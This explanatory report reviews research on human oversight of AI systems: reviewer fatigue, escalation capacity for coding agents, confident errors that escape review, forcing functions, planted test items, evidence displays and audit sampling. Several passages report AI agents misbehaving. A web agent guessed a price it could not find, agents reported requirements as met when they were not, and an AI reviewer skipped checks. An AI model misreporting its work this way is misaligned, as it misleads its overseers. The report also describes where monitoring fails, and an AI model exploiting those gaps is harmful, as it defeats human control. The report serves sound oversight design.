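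### When reviewers tire or change

People's accuracy tends to fall during long sessions, so the best division of work between reviewer and software may change as a session goes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that takes this into account. It decides whether to send each item to the reviewer based on the item itself and the number of items the reviewer has already judged. Each review makes the reviewer slightly less reliable later, so FALCON learns by trial and error over whole sessions when a review is worth that loss of accuracy. It also has to keep the reviewer's total workload within limits.

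The researchers assumed that a reviewer's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one set of tests, accuracy started at 70–90%, peaked at 80–100%, and could fall to 40–50%. They used four collections of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone under a microscope, and photographs people had labelled by emotion. Each session had 100 or 200 images.

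FALCON beat four earlier methods on all four collections. On everyday objects, its average accuracy over every possible division of the work was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method. The margins on the other collections were between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. The next table shows how the result for everyday objects depended on fatigue when each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on.

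| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON therefore adds little if reviewers don't tire, for example because their shifts are short. Another test used a decline measured in real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but it still simulated the individual answers.

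Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the reviewers and that real cases are not all equally tiring. Another simplification probably matters more. At a given level of fatigue, the simulated reviewer is equally likely to misjudge any image, including those that confuse the software. This makes deferral look better than it would if people and software struggled with the same images.

Mou and colleagues' system uses an item's position in the session and whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. It defers to the reviewer when their current chance of being right is at least as high as the software's. Because it doesn't assume a particular fatigue curve, it can also adapt to reviewers who improve with practice or recover after lunch.

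Most of their experts were simulated as well, but one test replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday images. For these three, the new method was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a method that ignored time. With 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. With simulated experts, accuracy on hate speech rose by about 0.9 to 1.4 points. On chest X-rays, the score for ranking patients with a condition above those without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. However, the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between the methods visible.

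Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. When the researchers withheld all information about whether the person's answers were right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. That information matters more when someone departs from their usual pattern, but the system gets it only for items it defers to them. If it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't discover that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an item occasionally to check. They also warn that the software takes over more decisions as it rates the person less reliable, which reduces oversight if the software is wrong.

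### Whether more escalation can make a system less safe

If each review makes the next one worse, sending more items to people could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this for AI coding agents using 125 possible actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. Turan had labelled each action as safe, needing approval or unacceptable. A language model gave most of the actions a risk score, and the software sent a person every action that scored at or above a threshold.

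The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews passes a capacity C, and then deteriorates:

reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, number of reviews − C)]

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, but is down to catching 60% of dangerous ones by the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. The software can therefore let dangerous actions through by escalating too few, or exhaust the reviewer into approving them by escalating too many.

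| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaks below full escalation. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The percentages also depend on the difficult set of actions and on a reviewer who never rests. The model has only one reviewer, but if three people, each with a capacity of 50, shared the 125 actions, each would judge about 42, and by the same formula they would catch every dangerous one. The model shows that an organisation shouldn't overload its reviewers, which it can avoid by hiring more of them or by escalating less.

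Turan also tested whether the labels were contested, by having a language model play three reviewers with different instructions. Agreement between the three was 0.52 on a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, so the test can't establish how often human experts would disagree about the same actions.

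### Confident mistakes never reach the queue

All these methods use software to estimate where software is likely to be wrong. If the software gets an item wrong and the estimate doesn't flag it, nobody reviews the item. In the example with 10,000 items and a 95% threshold, the software makes 85 mistakes that nobody sees. If the software is well calibrated, the organisation could predict about how many mistakes there will be, but not which of the 7,000 automatic decisions are wrong. For unfamiliar items, even the predicted number may be far too low.

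The harm-prevented rule has the same weakness. Suppose the software's error rate on benefit decisions is 3%, but it estimates 0.1%. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time and each error does 100 units of harm, the rule gives −0.9 instead of 2, so the software doesn't send the file to the reviewer. Michigan's fraud software was wrong in this way when it spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. The calculation didn't look doubtful, so a rule that deferred only doubtful cases would have missed most of the false accusations.

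In the police example, the danger may lie outside the item the software scores. OpenAI notes that a single message may seem harmless even when a pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, suggests something more worrying. Software that scored each message separately could pass all of them with high confidence. Software that scored whole conversations would do better, but it would still miss a plan the user expressed in terms it had never encountered.

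Reviewers' decisions provide training data only for the cases they see. DeCCaF's analysts see only the applications that the alert program flags, so the system can't learn from their decisions about fraud that never raises an alert. As more decisions accumulate, the system may get better at dividing up the flagged cases but no better at handling the others.

Organisations can add other checks to routing. A second model trained on different data may disagree with the first and so expose some of its confident mistakes, and a test for unfamiliar items may catch others. Organisations can also require a person to review every decision of a serious kind, such as a report to the police, whatever the software's confidence. This protects people from wrongful reports, but it doesn't catch threats that the software passes as harmless, because those never become proposed reports. The second model and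 the test for unfamiliar items can also be confidently wrong. To find the mistakes that remain, people have to read some items chosen at random, regardless of their scores.

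## How software can keep reviewers attentive

Sending reviewers the right items achieves little if they approve them without looking. Software controls how many items a reviewer receives, their order, and what appears on the screen beside each one, though it can't make anyone pay attention. Researchers have tested some possible measures in trials, while others rest mostly on what psychologists know about how attention fails.

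### Limits on workload

The simplest measure against fatigue and habitual approval is to give each person fewer items. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, which may vary with the level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A reviewer who reaches the limit sees no more items on screen that day.

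What happens to the items above the limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the software decides them alone, the limit protects the reviewer but not the people affected. A coding agent can usually wait for an answer and lose some time, but a family whose benefit is frozen can't. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a decision doesn't belong in an approval queue if it must happen faster than a competent person can review it. Someone should instead define in advance what the software may do alone, and keep this to actions it can quickly undo, such as blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour.

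The evidence for caps is indirect. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers did much worse after 50 requests. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decline at a company that generates video advertisements for online shops. Without help from software, one reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. Two weeks earlier, with the software's findings on screen, the same reviewer had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in the same three groups, so the last advertisements were no better than the first. But these figures come from one reviewer, and neither study shows where a cap should be.

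Breaks and rotation between tasks address the same decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of falling vigilance, only four of them done during real work. In one, radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another, with 16 radar operators, found no decline. A rule such as "rotate every 20 minutes" is therefore partly a guess. Five minutes away from the queue each hour takes up about 8% of reviewing time, and rotation also means staff must learn several sets of rules.

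### Judging before seeing the software's answer

Software can counter automation bias by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, then showing both and asking for a final decision if they differ. Researchers call designs like this, which make people stop and think, cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

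According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study in which 373 people used AI advice to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether doctors should see an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own, in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. One group saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. The other answered first, using ordinary references, and then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison with their own answer.

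| Doctors' answers | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, before seeing the AI's | 75% | – |
| Final answer after judging first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Final answer after seeing the AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The differences in final scores and time were not statistically significant. However, doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

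This doesn't refute the case for judging first. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so following it was usually wise, and the trial provides little evidence on whether judging first protects against bad advice. The doctors who judged first also pasted their answers into the conversation, and the AI seemed to anchor on them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Software can avoid this by running the model before giving it the reviewer's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for an assistant that offers to analyse the case before the doctor shares their reasoning.

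Judging first has drawbacks besides the extra minute. People often find the most effective forcing functions frustrating, and they may ignore advice that comes late. At a 2025 machine-learning conference, peer reviewers received AI feedback only after submitting their reviews. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) notes that this timing kept their judgements independent but reduced the number who used the feedback.

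Some experts already give software too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI outperformed 78% of them, yet using it did not improve their performance on average because they gave its advice too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposes showing clinicians the AI's answer only when they are unsure. But a confident reviewer can also be wrong, so software that hides its answer should probably still show it when it strongly conflicts with the reviewer's.

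### Test items hidden in the queue

Many airports test their security screeners during ordinary work. The X-ray system projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and they get feedback they would almost never get from real threats. The tests also measure performance, and at many airports EU rules require screeners who catch too few test images to retrain and pass an examination before they return to work.

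Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the test images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images and found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults appeared in 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image because it looked fake, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Screeners could also learn to look for signs of a test instead of weapons.

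A moderation team or benefits agency can avoid this problem by using real past cases. Reid and colleagues recommend that people with ample time first establish the right answer to each case. Managers can then compare those answers with what reviewers decide under normal pressure. The software must prevent tests from having real effects, for example by blocking payment when a reviewer approves a planted claim. Reviewers should know that tests occur, but not which items are tests.

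Test items raise attention more when real problems are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding one test for every 50 requests makes dangerous-looking requests about 21 times as common. In the million-item example, 31% of flags are already real violations, so tests would mainly measure attention rather than raise it. If tests are very rare, feedback could make reviewers miss more problems, since Caruso and colleagues found the low-prevalence effect only when people learned whether they were right.

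Each test takes time to prepare and as long to review as a normal item. A manager needs many tests to judge one reviewer. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 58% to 92%; for one who catches 160 of 200, the range is 74–85%. When the material is graphic, tests expose moderators to more of it. Tests can also only include failures that somebody has thought of.

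### Evidence instead of a score

The screen can show the reviewer the sentence, document or few seconds of video that led to the flag, together with the rule it may break. This gives the reviewer something to check, which a score such as 0.83 does not.

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google researchers tested two ways of showing moderators where software suspected a violation in a video. Moderators had limited time per video and hundreds of detailed rules to remember, so they could easily miss a brief violation. The first version drew the software's scores as a graph along the video's timeline. On ordinary traffic, with expert reviewers' decisions as the standard, it raised moderators' precision by 9.8% and recall by 1.4% compared with no help. A later version marked suspect segments, which moderators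 could accept or reject, and added a further 10.0% and 5.6%. The graph cut review time by 14% on violating videos longer than ten minutes. Reviews took 3% longer with the marked segments than with the graph, but moderators recorded 24% more segments per video.

The moderators accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the 40% precision the engineers had aimed for, though this doesn't prove that they accepted the right ones. Of the segments they reported, 56% did not overlap with any suggestion, so they were evidently looking beyond what the software suggested.

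A trial on debt cases gives stronger evidence. American courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes on each debt case, checking a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

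One study tested an assistant that states whether each requirement seems satisfied and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. The assistant discards any quotation it can't find in those documents. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and asked each student to review 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each.

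Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on the average requirement. The time savings were statistically significant for five of the seven requirements and ranged from 24% to 34%. Gains were largest when students had to search many pages for a fact, with errors about the balance owed, for example, falling by 62%.

Most of the improvement came from fewer mistaken objections to valid cases. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Students caught nine of these with the assistant and eight without it, so the trial can't show whether the assistant would prevent more unjust judgments. Students using the assistant sometimes followed wrong recommendations that unaided students would have rejected, but they caught most of its mistakes. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone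 on six of the seven requirements.

At the average pace in the trial, checking all seven requirements took nearly six minutes without help and a little over four with it. For a court that spends only four minutes per case, the main benefit may be a more thorough check in the same time. The trial participants were students with an explicit checklist, and experienced court staff may work differently.

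### When the software's verdict misleads

The debt-case assistant showed its verdict as well as its evidence, which usually helped because the verdict was usually right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied harder cases at Google DeepMind. Online workers checked factual sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker decided the cases it was confident about and left the workers 280 sentences, on which its own verdicts were right only about 60% of the time. One group worked unaided, and nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of three of the ten groups.

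| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |

Only the display that showed evidence without a verdict significantly improved overall accuracy. Combining the AI's confident decisions with judgements from several workers who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

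In a later round, when the workers had more practice, showing the evidence alone no longer helped, and the full display with a confidence score made them less accurate. An organisation that tests its screen on new staff may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Together, these trials suggest showing reviewers the software's verdict if it is usually right and they can quickly check it against the source. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. If the software sends reviewers its low-confidence cases, its verdicts are more likely to mislead them, so the screen should show only the evidence.

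Showing reviewers more than one possible answer may also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper calls this over-reliance, but even when the AI was wrong, people did no worse than they would have unaided, whereas many displays make them do worse.

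Reviewers can take longer when software points out problems. On the same 60 advertisements, Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewers took a median of 4.1 minutes with the software's findings and 2.9 without. With the findings, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who worked without them averaged 26%. Some of these extra marks may be mistakes. Reviewers accepted 75% of the software's findings about products, although only 46% of its product flags had been right in a separate test. The reviewed advertisements probably had more defects than those in the test, which could explain part of the gap, but without independent labels nobody can tell how much came from reviewers trusting the software too much.

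### Checking an AI agent's work

An agent's work is harder to display because it may take dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies using an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants watched the agent work and could read a full record of its actions. One task was to compare what a family would pay for annual aquarium passes and for daily tickets. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

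The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Participants also took over two minutes longer per task with the checklist than with the other designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried them out badly.

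For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each entry to the relevant step. Participants used both the original display and the new one.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

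The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much, and with 12 people even the time saving could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying because a more confident reviewer has less reason to look again. The green ticks beside completed requirements may be one cause. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so participants also saw a tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met. The debt-case assistant avoids part of this problem by quoting directly from the court files, since reviewers can check software more reliably against original sources than against its description of its own work.

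### Plans and single steps

A designer also has to decide how much a person approves at once. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, which could mean that they pay more attention to plans. Plans appear less often, describe the purpose of the work, and come when changing direction is easy.

But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose that a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single step and rejects a plan if they object to any part of it. For a plan with n independent steps:

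chance of rejection = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

At 16 steps this is 39%. So the two rejection rates could differ even if users paid the same attention to each step. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or have thought of something to add, and neither reason shows that they would notice a danger. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same harmful step in plans and in single requests, and compare how often people catch it.

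Even without that test, approving plans has a practical advantage, because one plan and two unusual steps are easier to read than 40 requests. Asking about every step can lead people to turn the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either used the mode that skips permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

People may approve a plan because it looks reasonable, as they did with the flowcharts. A plan also can't anticipate everything. In the aquarium task, nobody planned for a missing price. The agent should therefore ask again before it departs from the plan or does something irreversible. A benefits agency might similarly have officers review a claimant's whole case at once, since an officer who sees each missing document separately may not notice that one hospital stay explains them all.

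### Similar items together, and the power to stop them

Grouping similar posts saves time. If a spammer posts the same advertisement 500 times, one reviewer can examine it for five minutes instead of 500 reviewers spending a minute each. Reading the copies together can also expose a coordinated campaign or a faulty rule. But one wrong decision then affects all 500 posts. Similar posts may also mean different things. For example, a journalist may quote a threat to report on it.

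When software groups similar posts, reviewers should open a sample from each group. If 5% of a group are exceptions, a random sample of ten posts will include none of them about 60% of the time, and a reviewer would have to open 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Grouping works best when the posts are nearly identical and anything from an unusual account or setting is reviewed individually.

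A reviewer who discovers a faulty rule needs more than "approve" and "reject" buttons. Otherwise they may correct the same mistake repeatedly while the software makes it many more times elsewhere. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, undo its actions and pause a process. Participants in the agent studies also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative.

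A mistaken pause can let violations through or delay payments. An organisation can limit the damage by having a senior colleague confirm any pause longer than an hour. It also has to make sure that people can stop the system in practice, and Ghanem suggests regular drills that measure how long this takes.

### Measuring the reviewers

Managers can use data from several of these measures to check whether review is still working. Ghanem and Reid and colleagues propose similar indicators, but each can be misleading on its own.

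| Indicator | Warning sign | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test items caught | The rate falls during a shift | Kinds of failure that the tests don't include |
| Median review time | Much shorter than a careful reading takes | Careful readings that reach the wrong answer |
| Disagreement before seeing the software's answer | Almost none, although the software makes mistakes | Which of the two was right |
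| Override rate | Far below the software's error rate | Whether people changed the right decisions |
| Age of the oldest item | It keeps rising | The quality of the decisions |
| Time to stop the system in a drill | Longer than serious harm takes | Whether staff would dare to do it |

Ghanem also proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the software's own mistakes with how often they miss mistakes that someone else has planted:

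ratio = share of the software's own mistakes missed ÷ share of planted mistakes missed

If a reviewer misses 50% of the software's mistakes but only 20% of equally difficult planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2.5. The reviewer may be following the software or may tend to make the same mistakes. Either way, the reviewer adds less protection than results on the planted mistakes suggest. Ghanem predicts that the ratio is higher when people see the software's decision before making their own, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

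Managers should also include harmless test items, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted violation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 people and five interfaces, measures reviewers' sensitivity (d′) separately from their criterion, which is how readily they object. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of planted violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless test items, while another catches 90% and wrongly flags 11%. Both have a d′ of about 2.5, so they distinguish violations from harmless items equally well, but the second is readier to object. Clearer guidance about when to remove a post might make their decisions more consistent, whereas more training in recognising violations wouldn't.

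### The million-item queue, redesigned

In the original example, 80 reviewers work six hours a day and read 28,800 flags between them, at a minute each. Suppose 6,000 of the flags belong to 300 groups of near-identical posts, and each group takes five minutes to review. For the 2,400 most serious flags, reviewers record a judgement before seeing the software's, which adds 30 seconds per flag. The queue includes 500 test items a day, of which 100 are new and take five minutes each to prepare. Two senior reviewers handle reports of faulty rules and can pause those rules. Everyone takes a five-minute break each hour.

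| Measure | Reviewer minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Original queue | 28,800 |
| Grouping near-identical posts | −4,500 |
| Judging first on serious flags | +1,200 |
| Test items, including preparation | +1,000 |
| Two senior reviewers with power to pause rules | +720 |
| Breaks | +2,470 |
| Total | 29,690 |

The redesigned queue needs 83 people, three more than before. Grouping offsets most of the extra staffing that the other measures require, and without it the platform would need 97 people.

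The total assumes that showing evidence doesn't change the time per flag, which is the least certain part of the estimate. If showing evidence cut review time for the 22,800 individual flags by 26%, as in the debt-case trial, the platform would need 65 people. If review time rose by 41%, as in the advertising study, the platform would need 111. Short posts differ from both court files and video advertisements, so the platform would have to time its own reviewers before deciding how many to hire.

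The cap limits each person to 330 minutes of review a day. On an ordinary day it costs nothing extra, but if flags rise by 10%, enough work for about seven people has to wait. The platform can then temporarily hide the highest-scoring posts, slow down posting by new accounts or pay for reserve staff.

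## When checking can stop, and how to test it

The redesigned queue needs 83 people because about two flags in three are false alarms. If the classifier improved until almost every flag was right, employing those people would cost more than the mistakes they prevented. Before an organisation stops checking, it needs to know where that point is and whether its software has reached it.

### When a check costs more than it saves

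*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) addresses when checking can stop, using a search model that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Koopman studied how long to keep looking for a target that may not be there. Someone checking an AI's draft has the same problem, because the draft may contain no error.

In Lijo's example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error that is present, and ten more to repair it. An error that escapes costs somebody 600 minutes later on, so catching one saves 590. If there is an error, the reviewer finds it at a rate of one-fifth per minute. If a share q of drafts contain an error, checking therefore starts out saving q × 590 ÷ 5, or 118q minutes, for every minute spent. This is worthwhile only if 118q is more than 1. With κ for the average time to find an error, R for the repair time and c for the cost of an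 escaped error:

break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%

Each further minute is worth less, because the reviewer has probably found any error by then. The chance that an error remains unfound after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), so the next minute saves only 118q × e^(−V/κ). The reviewer should stop when this falls to 1, which gives:

best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ break-even error rate)

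If 5% of drafts contain an error, the best review time is 5 × ln(5.9), or about 9 minutes. The reviewer then catches 83% of the errors. Review, repairs and later losses total about 14 minutes per draft on average, compared with 30 if nobody checks.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
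| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

Above the break-even rate, more accurate software saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape, because a sensible reviewer responds by checking less. Fewer errors escape when they are easier to find. If highlighted evidence halved the average search to two and a half minutes, both the break-even rate and the share of drafts sent out with an error would fall to 0.42%.

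The result depends on whose losses count, as with the 30-cent check that a platform saved money by dropping. If the organisation bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, its break-even rate is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, so it would stop checking software that is wrong 5% of the time.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one serious error, that repairs always work and that reviewers never raise false alarms. It also assumes that reviewers decide in advance how long to look, and that their chance of finding an error stays the same from minute to minute. The assumption that they decide in advance matters little. If 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers stop at the first error they find, the share of drafts sent out with an error is 0.77% rather than 0.85%. But if the chance of finding an error changes during the search, the formula for the best search time no longer holds.

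The low-prevalence effect is a more serious complication for human reviewers. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but the model treats errors as equally easy to find at any error rate. Human checking may therefore stop being worthwhile at an error rate somewhat above 0.85%.

### When the reviewer believes the wrong error rate

Another assumption in the model is that the reviewer knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. They will check for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error. They appear to save 12 minutes per draft, but the total time lost, including later losses, rises by 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who instead believed that every draft contained an error would lose only 7 minutes per draft. If the error rate is uncertain, overestimating it loses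 less time than underestimating it.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. One Anthropic model checked one-page briefs, each with nine figures taken from three companies' financial filings. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the original figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

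In the main comparison, 30% of briefs contained an error. No wrong figure got through when the reviewer's instructions gave that rate. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes through escaped errors. All the harm came from doing fewer lookups, because the reviewer corrected every wrong figure that a lookup exposed.

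Warning the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one model, not people, and the model mostly did the arithmetic prompted by its instructions. In 96% of the reviews where the instructions gave the true error rate, it looked up either none of the figures or all nine, whereas Koopman's formula implies gradually longer checks. The result matters most for organisations that have one AI check another's work, because a single outdated error rate in the instructions could leave thousands of items unchecked.

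### How many clean audits it takes

An organisation can't read the error rate off the software, so somebody has to audit a random sample. If the true rate is q, the chance that k audited items all turn out to be correct is (1 − q)ᵏ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, the organisation needs enough clean audits to bring that chance down to 5%:

k = ln(20) ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean audits needed |
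|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In Lijo's example, the organisation can stop checking only after 352 audits without a single error. This test is hard to pass, since even software with an error rate of 0.42%, half the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time. The organisation can make the test easier to pass by auditing about 560 items and allowing one error, but it must choose the rule beforehand. If it restarts the count after every failure, even software that is too unreliable will eventually pass by chance.

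The audits must also cover the same kind of work and be thorough. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, the organisation needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352.

Sometimes the test justifies stopping. The model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. At a break-even rate of 4.5%, about 67 audits with no errors would have justified dropping the review. Using a cheaper model to draft and a stronger one to review also cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

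### Sampling the items that nobody saw

The hypothetical platform's classifier leaves 971,200 items a day unflagged, of which 1,000 break a rule. Its *elusion*, the share of unreviewed items that the search should have found, is therefore about 0.1%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) notes that elusion is used mostly in law, where teams search huge collections of documents for evidence.

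Reading every unflagged item would take 971 minutes per violation found, so it would be worthwhile only if the harm from a missed violation outweighed about 16 hours of a reviewer's time. That is plausible for a death threat but not for spam. For most kinds of violation, the platform should therefore leave the unflagged items unread, but it still needs to know how many violations they contain.

A random sample of 3,000 unflagged items should contain about three violations. If auditors find exactly three, the best estimate is that the classifier missed 971 violations in total, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to 2,800. Since the classifier caught 9,000, its recall could be anywhere from roughly 76% to 98%, even after more than eight working days of reviewer time spent checking the sample.

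The precision of the recall estimate depends on how many violations the auditors find, and only one item in 971 is a violation. To estimate recall to within two percentage points either way, they would need to find about 78 violations, which means reading roughly 76,000 items. The platform could spread this over three months with two or three auditors a day, but the estimate would then be an average over those months and could hide a recent failure.

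Small samples also tend to overstate the software's recall. A sample of 1,000 unflagged items has a 36% chance of containing no violations, which would suggest perfect recall. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to sample less. In one of Webber's examples, true recall was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%. A company that reports recall should also give the confidence interval.

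Auditors can estimate the number of missed violations more precisely, without reading more items, by sampling risky items more heavily. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged items scored just below the threshold and contain 800 of the missed violations, while the other 921,200 contain 200. The auditors read 1,000 items from the risky group and 2,000 from the rest. Because they read one in 50 of the risky items, they count each violation found there as 50. They count each violation found in the rest as about 460. Reading these 3,000 items gives an estimate as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 7,400.

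But they can't skip the low-risk group, because it contains the software's most confident mistakes. They would expect to find less than one violation in 2,000 items from that group, so their estimate of how many such mistakes there are would remain rough. Heavier sampling helps most with violations to which the software gives intermediate risk scores.

Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores this way at Pinterest produced between 6 and 11 times as many violations per sample as selecting items by views alone. In their simulation, the method narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Favouring risky items too strongly made the interval almost three times as wide as favouring them moderately, because a few low-risk items then had very large weights. When they made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates remained correct on average but became less precise.

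Even this isn't enough for the rarest violations. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company samples more heavily where violations are more likely, but often finds too few to estimate how common they are, so the company publishes only an upper limit.

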